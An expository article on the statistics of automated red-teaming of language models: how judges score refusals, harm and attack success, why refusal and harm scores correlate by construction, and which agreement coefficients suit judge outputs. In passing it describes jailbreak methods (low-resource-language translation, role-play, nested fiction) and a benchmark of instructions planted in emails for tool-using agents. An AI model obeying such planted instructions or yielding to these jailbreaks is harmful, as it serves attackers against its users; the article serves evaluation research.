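# Statistical relationships between judge scores, refusals and attack success in automated red-teaming

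## What an automated red-teaming run records

Automated red-teaming tests a language model by using software, rather than a person, to try to draw harmful output from it and grade the result. An attacker, which may be a fixed set of prompts, a search algorithm or a second language model, sends a request meant to get past the safeguards of the model under attack, called the target model. The target responds, and a judge, meaning any automatic procedure that labels or scores responses, rates the response. In many set-ups, the attacker then uses the rating to revise its prompt and try again, so one run can produce thousands of graded responses without anyone reading them.

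Each exchange yields three measurements: whether the target model refused, how harmful the judge rates the response, and whether the attack counts as a success. The share of attacks that succeed, or attack success rate (ASR), is usually the main result reported. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 report an ASR. The three measurements tend to move together, since a model that refuses seldom gives harmful help. Whether this correlation is evidence that the judge is measuring harm depends on how each measurement is produced.

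### The attempt table

An attempt is one attack prompt or conversation together with the target model's response. A finished run produces a table with one row per attempt. The table below is an invented example that covers every combination of two tasks, two target models and two attacks.

| Task | Target model | Attack | Refusal flag | Harm score (0–1) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news story | A | Role-play | no | 0.50 | no |
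| Fake news story | A | Translation | no | 0.00 | no |
| Fake news story | B | Role-play | no | 0.75 | yes |
| Fake news story | B | Translation | yes | 0.00 | no |
| False accusation letter | A | Role-play | yes | 0.00 | no |
| False accusation letter | A | Translation | yes | 0.00 | no |
| False accusation letter | B | Role-play | no | 1.00 | yes |
| False accusation letter | B | Translation | yes | 0.00 | no |

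The refusal flag is a yes/no label for whether the target model declined the request. The harm score is a judge's graded rating of how harmful the response is, or how useful to the attacker. Success is again yes or no, and here it means a harm score above 0.5. Averaging down the columns gives the usual summary figures:

- refusal rate = refusals ÷ attempts = 4/8 = 50%
- mean harm score = sum of harm scores ÷ attempts = 2.25/8 ≈ 0.28
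- ASR = successes ÷ attempts = 2/8 = 25%

Many papers compute ASR over tasks instead of attempts, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as a success if any of up to *K* responses to it passes the judge. In the invented table, two of the four attempts against Model B succeed, which gives an ASR of 50% over attempts. Both tasks have at least one successful attempt, so the ASR over tasks is 100%.

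In the second row, the response is neither a refusal nor harmful. Such responses are common in practice. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Guarani, and then translates the answer back. They read 50 final responses from one target model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only restated the request in English. When asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, the model paraphrased the request without refusing or writing the letter.

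### Phrase lists, classifiers and prompted judges

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases. A response counts as a refusal if it contains any phrase on the list and as a successful attack otherwise, so a single text search fills two columns of the table. The list that Wan and colleagues used has 37 entries and derives from work by Zou and colleagues in 2023. It includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", but also "never" and "is not". A full set of harmful instructions therefore counts as a refusal if it contains "is not", and a page of gibberish counts as a success if it contains none of the listed phrases.

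The advantage of phrase lists is their low cost. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 phrases as its main judge for about 215,000 responses, with no payments to a model provider. It also counts provider-level blocks and error messages as refusals, and requires a response to have at least ten characters to count as a success. The paper acknowledges that the list can mislabel a response that contains a refusal phrase but complies anyway, and can miss a refusal in unusual wording. It also reports results from a language-model judge.

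A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to output a label or a risk score. Its training data and input determine what it can detect. Meta's Llama Guard 3 receives the request and the response together and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI's Moderation service only the response, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming benchmark, determines only whether the response is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier that learned from human preferences between pairs of answers and returns a risk score.

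Prompted judges are general-purpose language models with grading instructions, which vary widely. One prompt in Wan and colleagues' comparison is little more than an instruction to rate the text's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and it omits the request that the text was answering. Another does not count vague answers, very short answers or mere discussion of the behaviour, and it requires actual code for a coding request. A third uses a scale from 0 to 10 on which high means *safe*, so anyone correlating its scores with another judge's has to reverse the scale first. The rubric of StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, covers whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is, and combines these into one score between 0 and 1.

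Some studies use these methods in sequence. *JailMeter* (2026) tabulates the criteria of earlier jailbreak papers, including one that filters out refusals with a phrase list and then sends the remaining responses to Llama Guard.

Song (2026) recounts in *Scoring Scorers* that early versions of PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, searched replies for the word "Sorry". The team switched to prompted judges because string matching could not handle more complex tests. These judges could wrongly flag off-topic replies, or harmless ones that sounded dangerous, and could pass harmful content that came with disclaimers and polite wording. Song also points out that naming the type of judge is not enough to identify it, because the system prompt, the rubric, the underlying model and its temperature (the setting for randomness in its output) can all change the scores.

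The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. For the translation attack, Nguyen and colleagues report an ASR of 96.0% under a phrase list, 62.7% under their trained classifier and 2.7% under a prompted judge with the StrongREJECT rubric. The paper does not make fully clear which candidate responses each judge received, so some of the gap may come from how responses were selected. The prompted judge was more lenient than the classifier on DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction. It labelled 56 of 150 cases as successes, while the classifier labelled none.

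### From a graded score to a success

When a judge returns a grade, someone has to decide which grades count as success. In the invented table, a grade above 0.5 counts, the rule that Nguyen and colleagues applied, so the first row, at exactly 0.50, is not a success. Changing the rule to "0.5 or more" would raise the ASR from 25% to 37.5% with the same responses.

Wan and colleagues measured this effect on 1,040 real responses. For one set of 1–5 ratings, counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave an ASR of 4.6%. Counting only scores of 5, a convention they found in the literature, gave 1.3%. For the judge with the 0–10 scale, the ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cut-off changed. Moving a cut-off has little effect when few scores lie near it, and most of this judge's scores were 0 or 10.

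In some systems, the success label also determines which rows are recorded. PyRIT uses separate scores for whether the response achieved the attacker's objective (true/false) and how harmful it was (1–5, rescaled to a decimal). In a multi-turn attack, a "true" score ends the conversation immediately, as Song explains. A false positive in turn two therefore prevents turns three to ten from running.

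### Checking a judge against reference labels

To find out how often a judge errs, researchers compare its output with reference labels, usually human ones, for the same responses. Suppose people have labelled 200 responses and found 40 harmful. (These counts are invented too.)

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Judge does not flag it | 8 | 144 | 152 |
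| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge flags, here 32 of 40 (80%). Specificity is the share of truly harmless responses that it leaves unflagged, here 144 of 160 (90%). Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, here 32 of 48 (about 67%). Precision is lower than the other two because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones four to one, so a false-alarm rate of only 10% adds 16 false flags to the 32 correct ones. Computed from this judge's flags, the ASR would be 24%, compared with 20% from the reference labels.

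All of these figures treat the reference label as the truth, and people assign that label. For PyRIT, members of Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred examples. In the study by Wan and colleagues, one author labelled all 1,040 responses using a written criterion that varies with the severity of the request. A response about weapons or hacking meets the criterion if it agrees and gives steps, even if the steps would not work, whereas fake news or insults must plausibly cause harm. Wan and colleagues present the labels as one explicit point of reference and do not claim that another annotator would agree with every one.

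One of their examples shows how much the result depends on the criterion. A target model asked to write fake news produces an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and adds a note that the story is false.

- Under a phrase list the attack succeeds, because the response contains no refusal phrase.
- Under a safety classifier the label depends on the classifier's categories of harm. One with a misinformation category may flag the headline, and one without may let it through.
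- A human annotator may well decide that nobody could come to harm from it, and mark the attack as failed.

In one experiment, Llama-3 answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody.

Not all of these disagreements should be called errors. A phrase list can correctly detect the absence of refusal phrases, but a problem arises when someone reads its output as a measure of harm. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property, or "construct", that its users take it to measure. Here the construct is harmfulness, and attack success is one attempt to make it countable. Wan and colleagues found a stark example in a classifier for toxic language, which may measure toxicity well. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 responses,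 but none of the 48 that the annotator had labelled as successful attacks, because most harmful instructions contain no toxic wording.

### Petri and the scoring of whole conversations

Developers now apply the same loop to much more than single harmful requests. A prominent example is Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025. Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, has since taken over its development.

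The attacker in Petri, called the auditor, is a language model that starts from a "seed", a short description of a scenario to test. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor writes a system message for the target model, declares any tools the scenario needs, makes up their results and plays the user. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach, and the target model keeps no memory of the abandoned branch. The conversation runs for up to 30 turns by default. The judge, another language model, then receives the whole transcript, including abandoned branches.

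Petri's judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, of which the current version has 38, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The original list, in Anthropic's *Scorer* documentation, has separate dimensions for cooperation with human misuse and for over-refusal, meaning refusal of a harmless request. A refusal can therefore lower the misuse score or raise the over-refusal score, depending on the request, whereas a simple refusal flag would record both cases the same way. Other dimensions grade the test itself, such as whether the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to check those first, because target scores from a failed audit are noise. For every dimension scored above 1, the judge also writes a justification that cites numbered messages, so a person can look up the passage behind a suspicious score.

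Petri has no built-in success column, but a researcher can create one by applying a cut-off to the judge scores. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) launch post includes a study of when models report wrongdoing to outsiders, which counted only transcripts with a judge score of 9 or 10.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target model on 181 seeds with two different auditors and had three judges score every transcript, which makes 1,086 scores per model on each dimension. It warns that even with this many scores, the absolute values of the averages mean little. They depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly provoke the behaviour in question, and that number is largely arbitrary. Differences between target models on the same seeds and rubric are more informative.

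Developers rely on such comparisons. Anthropic states that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of how it tests whether models will sabotage AI research. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes, citing its automated behavioural audit, that the model cooperates with misuse less than any other it tested. Part of the appeal of such audits is that they can use long conversations. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes a 13 November paper in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

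### Moving together and tracking harm

The attempt table alone can show whether its columns are correlated, for example whether attempts with a refusal flag have low harm scores, or whether target models that refuse more often have a lower ASR. This is easily confused with the question of whether any column tracks harm, which requires information from outside the table, such as reference labels or evidence of what a reader could do with the response.

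A strong correlation between refusal and recorded success does not show that the successful responses were harmful. If a phrase list fills both the refusal and the success column, the two are perfectly negatively correlated in every run that contains both outcomes, even if every response without a refusal phrase is harmless. Conversely, an accurate harm score would correlate only weakly with the refusal flag for an attack like the translation one, where many responses neither refuse nor help.

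## Why refusal and harm scores correlate by definition

Refusal flags and harm scores correlate partly because many common scoring rules give refusals the lowest harm score. Under such a rule, the correlation would appear whatever the other responses contained. A researcher can work out the rule's effect before running any attacks.

In the extreme case, the same phrase list fills both the refusal and the success column. A response that contains a listed phrase gets a 1 for refusal and a 0 for success, and any other response gets the reverse. The correlation is then exactly −1, as measured by Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line. Researchers still use phrase lists this way. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for removing harmful examples from fine-tuning data, defines attack success rate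 (ASR) as the share of responses that contain no refusal keyword.

### The StrongREJECT formula

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, object to this definition of success, because a response can avoid refusing without giving the attacker anything useful. They tried to reproduce a published attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported ASR of 43% against GPT-4, but the responses they got were generally vacuous or incoherent.

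In their own rubric, the ratings for how specific and how convincing a response is run from 1 to 5. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, they compute:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response that does not refuse and gets the middle rating on both scales scores 0.5. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings, because the first factor is 0. A response that does not refuse but gets the lowest rating on both scales also scores 0, so gibberish no longer counts as a success.

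Multiplying the factors makes sense as a description of usefulness, since an attacker needs a target model that is both willing and able to help. However, the formula creates part of any correlation between the refusal flag and the score.

### Deriving the correlation

Suppose that a share p of the responses are refusals. Among the remaining responses, the scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The correlation follows in four steps:

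- The mean of the refusal flag is p, and its variance is p(1 − p).
- The mean score over all responses is (1 − p)μ, because refusals contribute only zeros.
- The flag multiplied by the score is 0 in every row, since one or the other is always 0. The covariance, which is the mean of the products minus the product of the means, is therefore −p(1 − p)μ.
- The variance of the score over all responses is (1 − p)(σ² + μ²) − (1 − p)²μ², which simplifies to (1 − p)(σ² + pμ²).

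Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the two variances gives:

r = −μ√p / √(σ² + pμ²)

If half of the responses are refusals scored 0, and the scores of the rest have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between refusal and harm score is about −0.90. Refusal then accounts for about 82% of the variance in the scores (r² ≈ 0.82).

Only the mean and spread of the non-refusal scores enter the formula, so shuffling those scores among the non-refusals would not change r, even if a full set of instructions received the score of a joke. A judge that recognised every refusal but scored all other responses at random would therefore get the same r as a judge that scored them accurately, provided the mean and spread of those scores were the same.

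The correlation also depends on the refusal rate. With the same μ and σ, r is about −0.69 when 10% of responses are refusals and about −0.94 when 90% are. Two studies that use the same judge can therefore report different correlations only because one attacked a target model that refuses more often.

A more accurate judge can produce a weaker correlation. Suppose that half of the non-refusals are empty, like the restated requests that Nguyen and colleagues found with their translation attack. A lenient judge gives the empty and useful halves the same distribution of scores, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A strict judge gives the useful half those same scores but gives the empty half 0, which lowers the mean for all non-refusals to 0.3 and raises the standard deviation to about 0.33.

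| Refusal rate | r with the lenient judge | r with the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.69 | −0.28 |
| 50% | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| 90% | −0.94 | −0.65 |

Anyone who took a strong negative correlation as a sign of a good judge would choose the lenient one.

The formula also covers yes/no success labels. If a share q of the non-refusals are successes, then μ = q and σ² = q(1 − q), and the correlation becomes:

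r = −√(pq / (1 − q + pq))

When q = 1, every response that isn't a refusal counts as a success, as with the phrase list, and r = −1. In the invented table of eight attempts, half of the responses are refusals and half of the rest are successes, so the refusal flag has a correlation of about −0.58 with success. The flag's correlation with the harm score is about −0.73.

Small differences in implementation can change these values. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, Inspect, uses the same formula, but its scores range from 0 to 5 and its documentation doesn't mention rescaling the two ratings. If the ratings enter the formula on a scale of 1 to 5, an empty response that does not refuse scores at least 1, while a refusal still scores 0. For the strict judge at a 50% refusal rate, this would strengthen the correlation from −0.54 to −0.76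 with the same responses and ratings.

### Harm scales that start at refusal

Other scales create the dependence through the wording of their levels. Hu and colleagues report a keyword-based ASR and an average harm score from GPT-4.1, which rates responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (following through on the harmful request). A response that expresses willingness to obey unsafe instructions gets a 4 even if it contains no specific harmful information, so the upper part of the scale partly measures willingness.

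Hu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a Llama model on a mixture of ordinary and harmful data, applied different defences, and put 100 harmful questions to each copy. If every response with a refusal keyword scored 1 and every other response scored 5, the average harm score would be exactly 1 + 4 × ASR. For one set of harmful training data, called LATharm, the results are close to this line:

| Model | ASR | 1 + 4 × ASR | Reported harm score |
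|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| LATharm, training data filtered with OpenAI Moderation | 0.75 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| LATharm, no defence | 0.98 | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| Red-teaming data, no defence | 0.16 | 1.64 | 1.31 |

In the first three rows, the harm score adds almost nothing to the keyword search. The last row comes from a model fine-tuned on milder harmful data from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, and its harm score is well below the line. The 16 responses without a refusal keyword averaged at most 2.9, just under the level that the rubric labels "borderline". Here the judge does add information, because many of the responses that the keyword search counted as successes were not very harmful.

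*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 630 questions about 76 types of crime, has no separate refusal label. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated responses from 1 to 5, and Tseng, Li and colleagues defined the refusal rate as the percentage of responses that scored 1. They used this rate to judge whether Gemma-2B, the smallest model they tested, had such low harm scores because it was well protected or because it was too weak to write useful answers. Its refusal rate ranged from 62.9% to 92.4% depending on the attack, and they concluded that the low scores mainly reflect safety training.

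The refusal rate is weak evidence for this conclusion. If the judge also gives a 1 to incoherent or irrelevant answers, a model that tries to help and fails will appear to refuse. Tseng and colleagues also report that when Gemma-2B did comply, its answers had several steps and were about as specific as those of larger models. This is better evidence of capability, but it covers only responses that the judge had already rated above 1.

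A definition like this guarantees a strong correlation. Subtracting 1 from every score turns the refusals into zeros, so the formula for r applies, and every other response now scores between 1 and 4. At a refusal rate of 62.9%, no possible set of scores for the other responses can bring r closer to zero than about −0.73. (The extreme case has four-fifths of them at the second-lowest level and one-fifth at the highest.)

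Human ratings can have the same problem. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to eight models that accept both text and images, two generations from each of four product families, and collected 82,256 human harm ratings of the responses. Annotators rated each response from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5, and for responses rated 1 they also recorded whether the model had declined entirely. The main statistical analysis used only the five-point rating, which gives a refusal and a helpful but harmless answer the same score of 1.

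The Claude models had the lowest harm ratings and the highest refusal rates. Ford and colleagues attribute their apparent safety to frequent refusal rather than to safer answers. This is plausible, but their analysis cannot measure how much refusals and safer answers each contribute, and they list as a limitation that they did not model refusal as a separate outcome. In their comparison over time, the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors and had higher ASRs. The lower refusal rates could explain the whole increase, or the answers could also have become more harmful.

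### One judge prompt for two labels

Even when a harm scale allows refusals to receive any score, refusal and harm scores can depend on each other if the same judge assigns both at once. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) tested command-line agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and writing files. A single prompt tells the judge to state whether the agent refused, summarise what it did, and then rate from 0 to 100 how much the response would help the user carry out the harmful action.

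The judge writes the refusal label before the rating. Because a language model generates each word from the text before it, the label can influence the rating. If the judge misinterprets a run, the error can also affect both answers. Neither effect has a fixed size, unlike the zero in the StrongREJECT formula. Asking for the label and the rating in separate prompts would help measure these effects.

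Song and Qi then combine the labels in a formula adapted from StrongREJECT. They multiply the share of runs without a refusal by the average of two ratings for those runs, the harm rating above and a rating of potential catastrophic damage from a separate judge prompt. In their hardest test, all eight models had a refusal rate of 0% and combined scores between 65.3 and 82.8.

The correlation is undefined for these results because the refusal column contains only zeros. Its variance is therefore 0, and the formula for r would divide by zero. The models' scores still differ by up to 17.5 points, entirely because of what the models did after complying.

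GPT-5.2's 0% refusal rate depends on a manual correction. The judge had flagged two runs as refusals, but Song and Qi inspected them and found that both had produced complete harmful material described in safety-oriented language. The original labels would have allowed a correlation to be computed for GPT-5.2, but only because of those two labeling errors.

### AgentHarm's separate refusal judge

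AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents that use tools, keeps refusal and harm scores more separate. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) describes AgentHarm's scoring and applies it to 176 tasks. Each task has its own rubric, which a judge model (GPT-4o by default) uses to score the agent's work from 0 to 1, with partial credit where the rubric allows it.

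A second judge checks all of the agent's messages for refusals, because an agent may refuse after it has already used some tools. A single refusal marks the whole run as refused. An agent that looked up a victim's address and then declined to write a threatening letter could therefore be marked as refused and still have a harm score above 0.

If refused runs have an average harm score of μ₀ and the other runs have an average of μ₁, the covariance between refusal and harm is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). StrongREJECT sets μ₀ to 0 in advance. In AgentHarm, μ₀ has to be measured, so the correlation could be close to zero. It will usually be negative because an agent that refuses at the start does no harmful work, but that results from the agent's behaviour, not the scoring rule.

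Yildirim's results suggest that refused runs sometimes earn credit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 88.6% of the harmful tasks and had an average harm score of 10.2%. If every refused run had scored 0, the other 11.4% of runs must have averaged about 89%. The same model averaged only 64.2% on harmless versions of the tasks. Partial harm in refused runs would explain the gap, but so would a tendency to comply mainly with tasks that were easy to complete. Separate averages for refused and other runs would show which explanation is right.

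### Analysing refusal and harm in two parts

A two-part analysis avoids the built-in correlation by measuring refusal and harm separately. The first part measures how often the target model refuses, across all responses. The second measures conditional harm, or how harmful the non-refusals are. Statisticians call this a hurdle model because the second part includes only responses that clear the first hurdle by not being refusals.

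Each part can have its own regression. The first predicts the refusal flag from the target model, attack and task, and would normally be a logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes/no outcome. The second predicts the harm score and leaves out the refusals. It should keep non-refusals that scored 0, since these are the failed and empty answers that distinguish a strict judge from a lenient one. Treating every score of 0 as a refusal would repeat the problem with LJ-Bench's definition.

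For yes/no success labels, the two parts combine into a simple identity:

ASR = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate among non-refusals

In the invented table of eight attempts, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, as before. Models A and B each refuse half of the attempts against them, but none of the other attempts on A succeed and all of those on B do, so their ASRs are 0% and 50%. Refusal explains none of this difference. If several models had the same nonzero success rate among non-refusals but different refusal rates, their refusal rates and ASRs would have a correlation of exactly −1.

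The same reasoning helps interpret Yildirim's results from adding a short jailbreak prompt to AgentHarm's harmful tasks. The last column below is the average harm score divided by the share of runs without a refusal. This is the maximum possible conditional harm, and it is the actual value if all refused runs scored 0.

| Target model | Refusal rate, without → with jailbreak | Average harm score | Highest possible conditional harm |
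|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7% → 0.0% | 38.9% → 85.3% | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% → 44.9% | 23.3% → 22.8% | 0.61 → 0.41 |
| GPT 5-mini | 44.3% → 70.5% | 16.0% → 13.2% | 0.29 → 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.6% → 94.9% | 10.2% → 4.3% | 0.89 → 0.84 |

For DeepSeek 3.2, refusals disappeared and harm rose sharply, as expected. Most of the rise would have occurred even if conditional harm had stayed at 0.74. For Gemini 3 Pro, the refusal rate fell by 17 percentage points but the average harm score hardly changed, possibly because the jailbreak made the model more willing to help but worse at the task. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to reduce a model's capabilities. Averaging harm over all runs would hide both changes.

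Another possible reason is that the tasks Gemini 3 Pro stopped refusing were harder than those it had attempted all along. The main weakness of the second part, conditional harm, is that it compares different sets of tasks whenever refusal patterns differ. Similarly, a target model that refuses everything except mild requests will have low conditional harm, even if it would answer dangerous requests in full if it stopped refusing them. Comparing models only on tasks that all of them attempted reduces this problem but discards data, which is already scarce when refusal rates are high. At a 95% refusal rate, a run of 200 attempts provides only ten responses for measuring conditional harm.

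The identity for ASR also holds only if refusals never count as successes. A phrase list or the StrongREJECT formula guarantees this, but it can fail when different judges score refusal and harm. One of Hu and colleagues' models, fine-tuned on maths problems and harmful examples, had an ASR of 0.97 on 100 questions, so three of its responses contained a refusal keyword. Its average harm score was 5.00, the maximum, so those three responses must also have received the top score. The keyword list includes "do not" and "will not", which can easily appear in a set of instructions.

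When some refusals do count as successes, the identity needs a second term:

ASR = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate among non-refusals + refusal rate × success rate among refusals

The extra term matters most for target models that refuse often. With a refusal rate of 90% and a success rate of 20% among non-refusals, the simple identity gives an ASR of 2%. If 5% of the refusals also count as successes, the ASR rises to 6.5%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are responses flagged as refusals. Counting the responses for each combination of refusal and success is enough to reveal this overlap.

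## Correlation and agreement coefficients for judge outputs

In an attempt table, a refusal flag has two possible values, a harm score on a 1–5 scale has five, and a classifier's risk score can have thousands. Pearson's r works on all of them, but other coefficients suit flags and coarse scales better. None of these correlations measures whether two judges give the same response the same label. This is called agreement, and it needs separate coefficients.

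### A second judge for 178 attempts

Most of the coefficients can be computed from one real table. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested whether language-model agents that use business software such as Gmail and Salesforce obey instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or document. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each attempt a success, a partial success or a failure. Haiku had also written the attacks, so its labels might have been biased in their favour. To check this, Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 judge 178 of the same recorded attempts.

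| | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: partial | GPT-5.4: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: success | 60 | 3 | 2 | 65 |
| Haiku: partial | 2 | 24 | 1 | 27 |
| Haiku: fail | 0 | 11 | 75 | 86 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 78 | 178 |

They count partial successes as harm, which reduces the table to two labels:

| | GPT-5.4: harm | GPT-5.4: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: harm | 89 | 3 | 92 |
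| Haiku: no harm | 11 | 75 | 86 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 178 |

For two yes/no labels, the usual correlation is the phi coefficient (φ). If a and d are the counts on which the judges agree (89 and 75) and b and c are the other two, then:

φ = (ad − bc) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

Here φ = (89 × 75 − 3 × 11) / √(92 × 86 × 100 × 78) ≈ 0.85. *smartcor* (2026) proves that φ equals Pearson's r when "yes" is coded as 1 and "no" as 0. Like r, φ is undefined when either label never varies.

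### Coefficients for graded scores

The point-biserial correlation between a flag and a graded score is also Pearson's r. It equals (M₁ − M₀) × √(p(1 − p)) / s, where M₁ and M₀ are the mean scores with and without the flag, p is the share of responses with the flag, and s is the standard deviation of all the scores. The correlation derived earlier between refusal and harm score is the special case in which M₁ is 0.

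Pearson's r treats the step from 1 to 2 on a harm scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which few rubrics justify. Rank correlations use only the order of the scores. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on the ranks, with tied scores sharing their average rank. Haiku's 86 failures occupy ranks 1 to 86, so each is ranked 43.5. For the three-way table, ρ is about 0.91.

Kendall's τ-b compares responses in pairs. A pair is concordant if both judges put the same response higher, and discordant if they put different ones higher. With C concordant and D discordant pairs out of N, and with T₁ and T₂ pairs tied for the first and second judge:

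τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

The 178 attempts make 15,753 pairs, of which 8,860 are concordant, 91 are discordant, and the rest are tied for at least one judge. τ-b is 0.885, but without the correction for ties, (C − D)/N is only 0.56. Ties matter most for yes/no labels. *Modeling Count Data via Copulas* (2020) shows that, for such labels, the uncorrected versions of Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ cannot exceed 0.5 and 0.75, which is a good reason to check which version a program computes.

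The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) also compares a score with a flag. It is the probability that a random response with the flag scores higher than a random one without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that the score doesn't separate the two groups. With Haiku's three labels as the score and GPT-5.4's harm label as the flag, AUROC is about 0.93.

AUROC needs no cut-off and doesn't depend on how common the flag is, but it is as vulnerable to built-in dependence as r. If every refusal scores 0 and every other response scores above 0, the harm score separates refusals from non-refusals with an AUROC of 1.

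The tetrachoric correlation assumes that each yes/no label reflects an unobserved, normally distributed variable, such as perceived harmfulness, and that a judge outputs "yes" when this variable passes a threshold. Software sets each judge's threshold to match how often that judge outputs "yes", then finds the correlation between the two unobserved variables that best reproduces the four counts in the two-by-two table of the judges' labels. The polychoric correlation does the same for scales with more than two ordered levels.

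For Haiku and GPT-5.4, the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.98, well above the φ of 0.85 from the same counts. It estimates the correlation between the judges' underlying continuous scores, and is only meaningful if those scores are roughly jointly normal. That is doubtful for a judge that gives mostly 0s and 10s, and for refusal, which may be a distinct kind of response rather than the low end of a scale. If no refusal counts as a success, the cell for successful refusals is empty and the tetrachoric correlation between refusal and success is −1, whatever the other counts are.

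### Correlation without agreement

Suppose Judge A gives six responses the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and Judge B always scores two points higher. Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ-b are all 1, but the judges never give the same response the same score. If a score of 3 or more counts as a success, the ASR is 33% according to Judge A and 100% according to Judge B. This difference doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to know which responses are worse, but it does matter when reporting an ASR.

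Raw agreement, the share of responses with matching labels, would reveal the problem. However, two judges who label at random will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept its overall rate for each label but assigned labels independently of the other judge. In the harm/no-harm table, Pₒ is 164/178, or 92.1%, and Pₑ is 50.2%, which gives a κ of 0.84. Dingeto and Leeney also report a κ of 0.83 for the three-way table.

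Ordinary κ treats a disagreement between success and failure as no worse than one between success and partial success. Weighted κ penalises disagreements by their distance:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

The two judges were one step apart on 17 attempts and two steps apart on 2. Linear weights give a penalty of 1 for a one-step gap and 2 for a two-step gap, for a total of 21 against about 170 expected by chance, so κ is 0.88. Quadratic weights give penalties of 1 and 4, and κ rises to 0.91. For the six invented responses, ordinary κ is −0.13 and quadratic κ is 0.25, because the quadratic version gives some credit for the matching order.

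*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* classes κ with φ as a measure of association rather than of agreement. For two yes/no labels, κ is 0 exactly when φ is 0, even if most of the labels match. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) shows how close the two are. If the judges flag shares p₁ and p₂ of the responses, then:

κ = φ × 2√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁))

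The multiplier is 1 when both judges flag the same share and falls as the difference between their shares grows. Haiku flags 52% and GPT-5.4 flags 56%, so the multiplier is 0.996 and the coefficients are nearly equal.

In 11 of the 14 disagreements about harm, GPT-5.4 called the attempt harmful and Haiku did not. Dingeto and Leeney would expect the opposite if Haiku had exaggerated the success of its own attacks. A κ of 0.84 is weaker evidence of accuracy, since two language models can make the same mistakes.

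### The ceiling on phi

φ can only reach 1 if both judges flag the same share of responses. Suppose p₁ is the smaller share. The overlap is greatest when the more lenient judge also flags everything that the stricter one flags, so that a share p₁ of the responses gets both flags. Substituting this into the formula for φ gives the ceiling:

φ_max = √[p₁(1 − p₂) / ((1 − p₁)p₂)]

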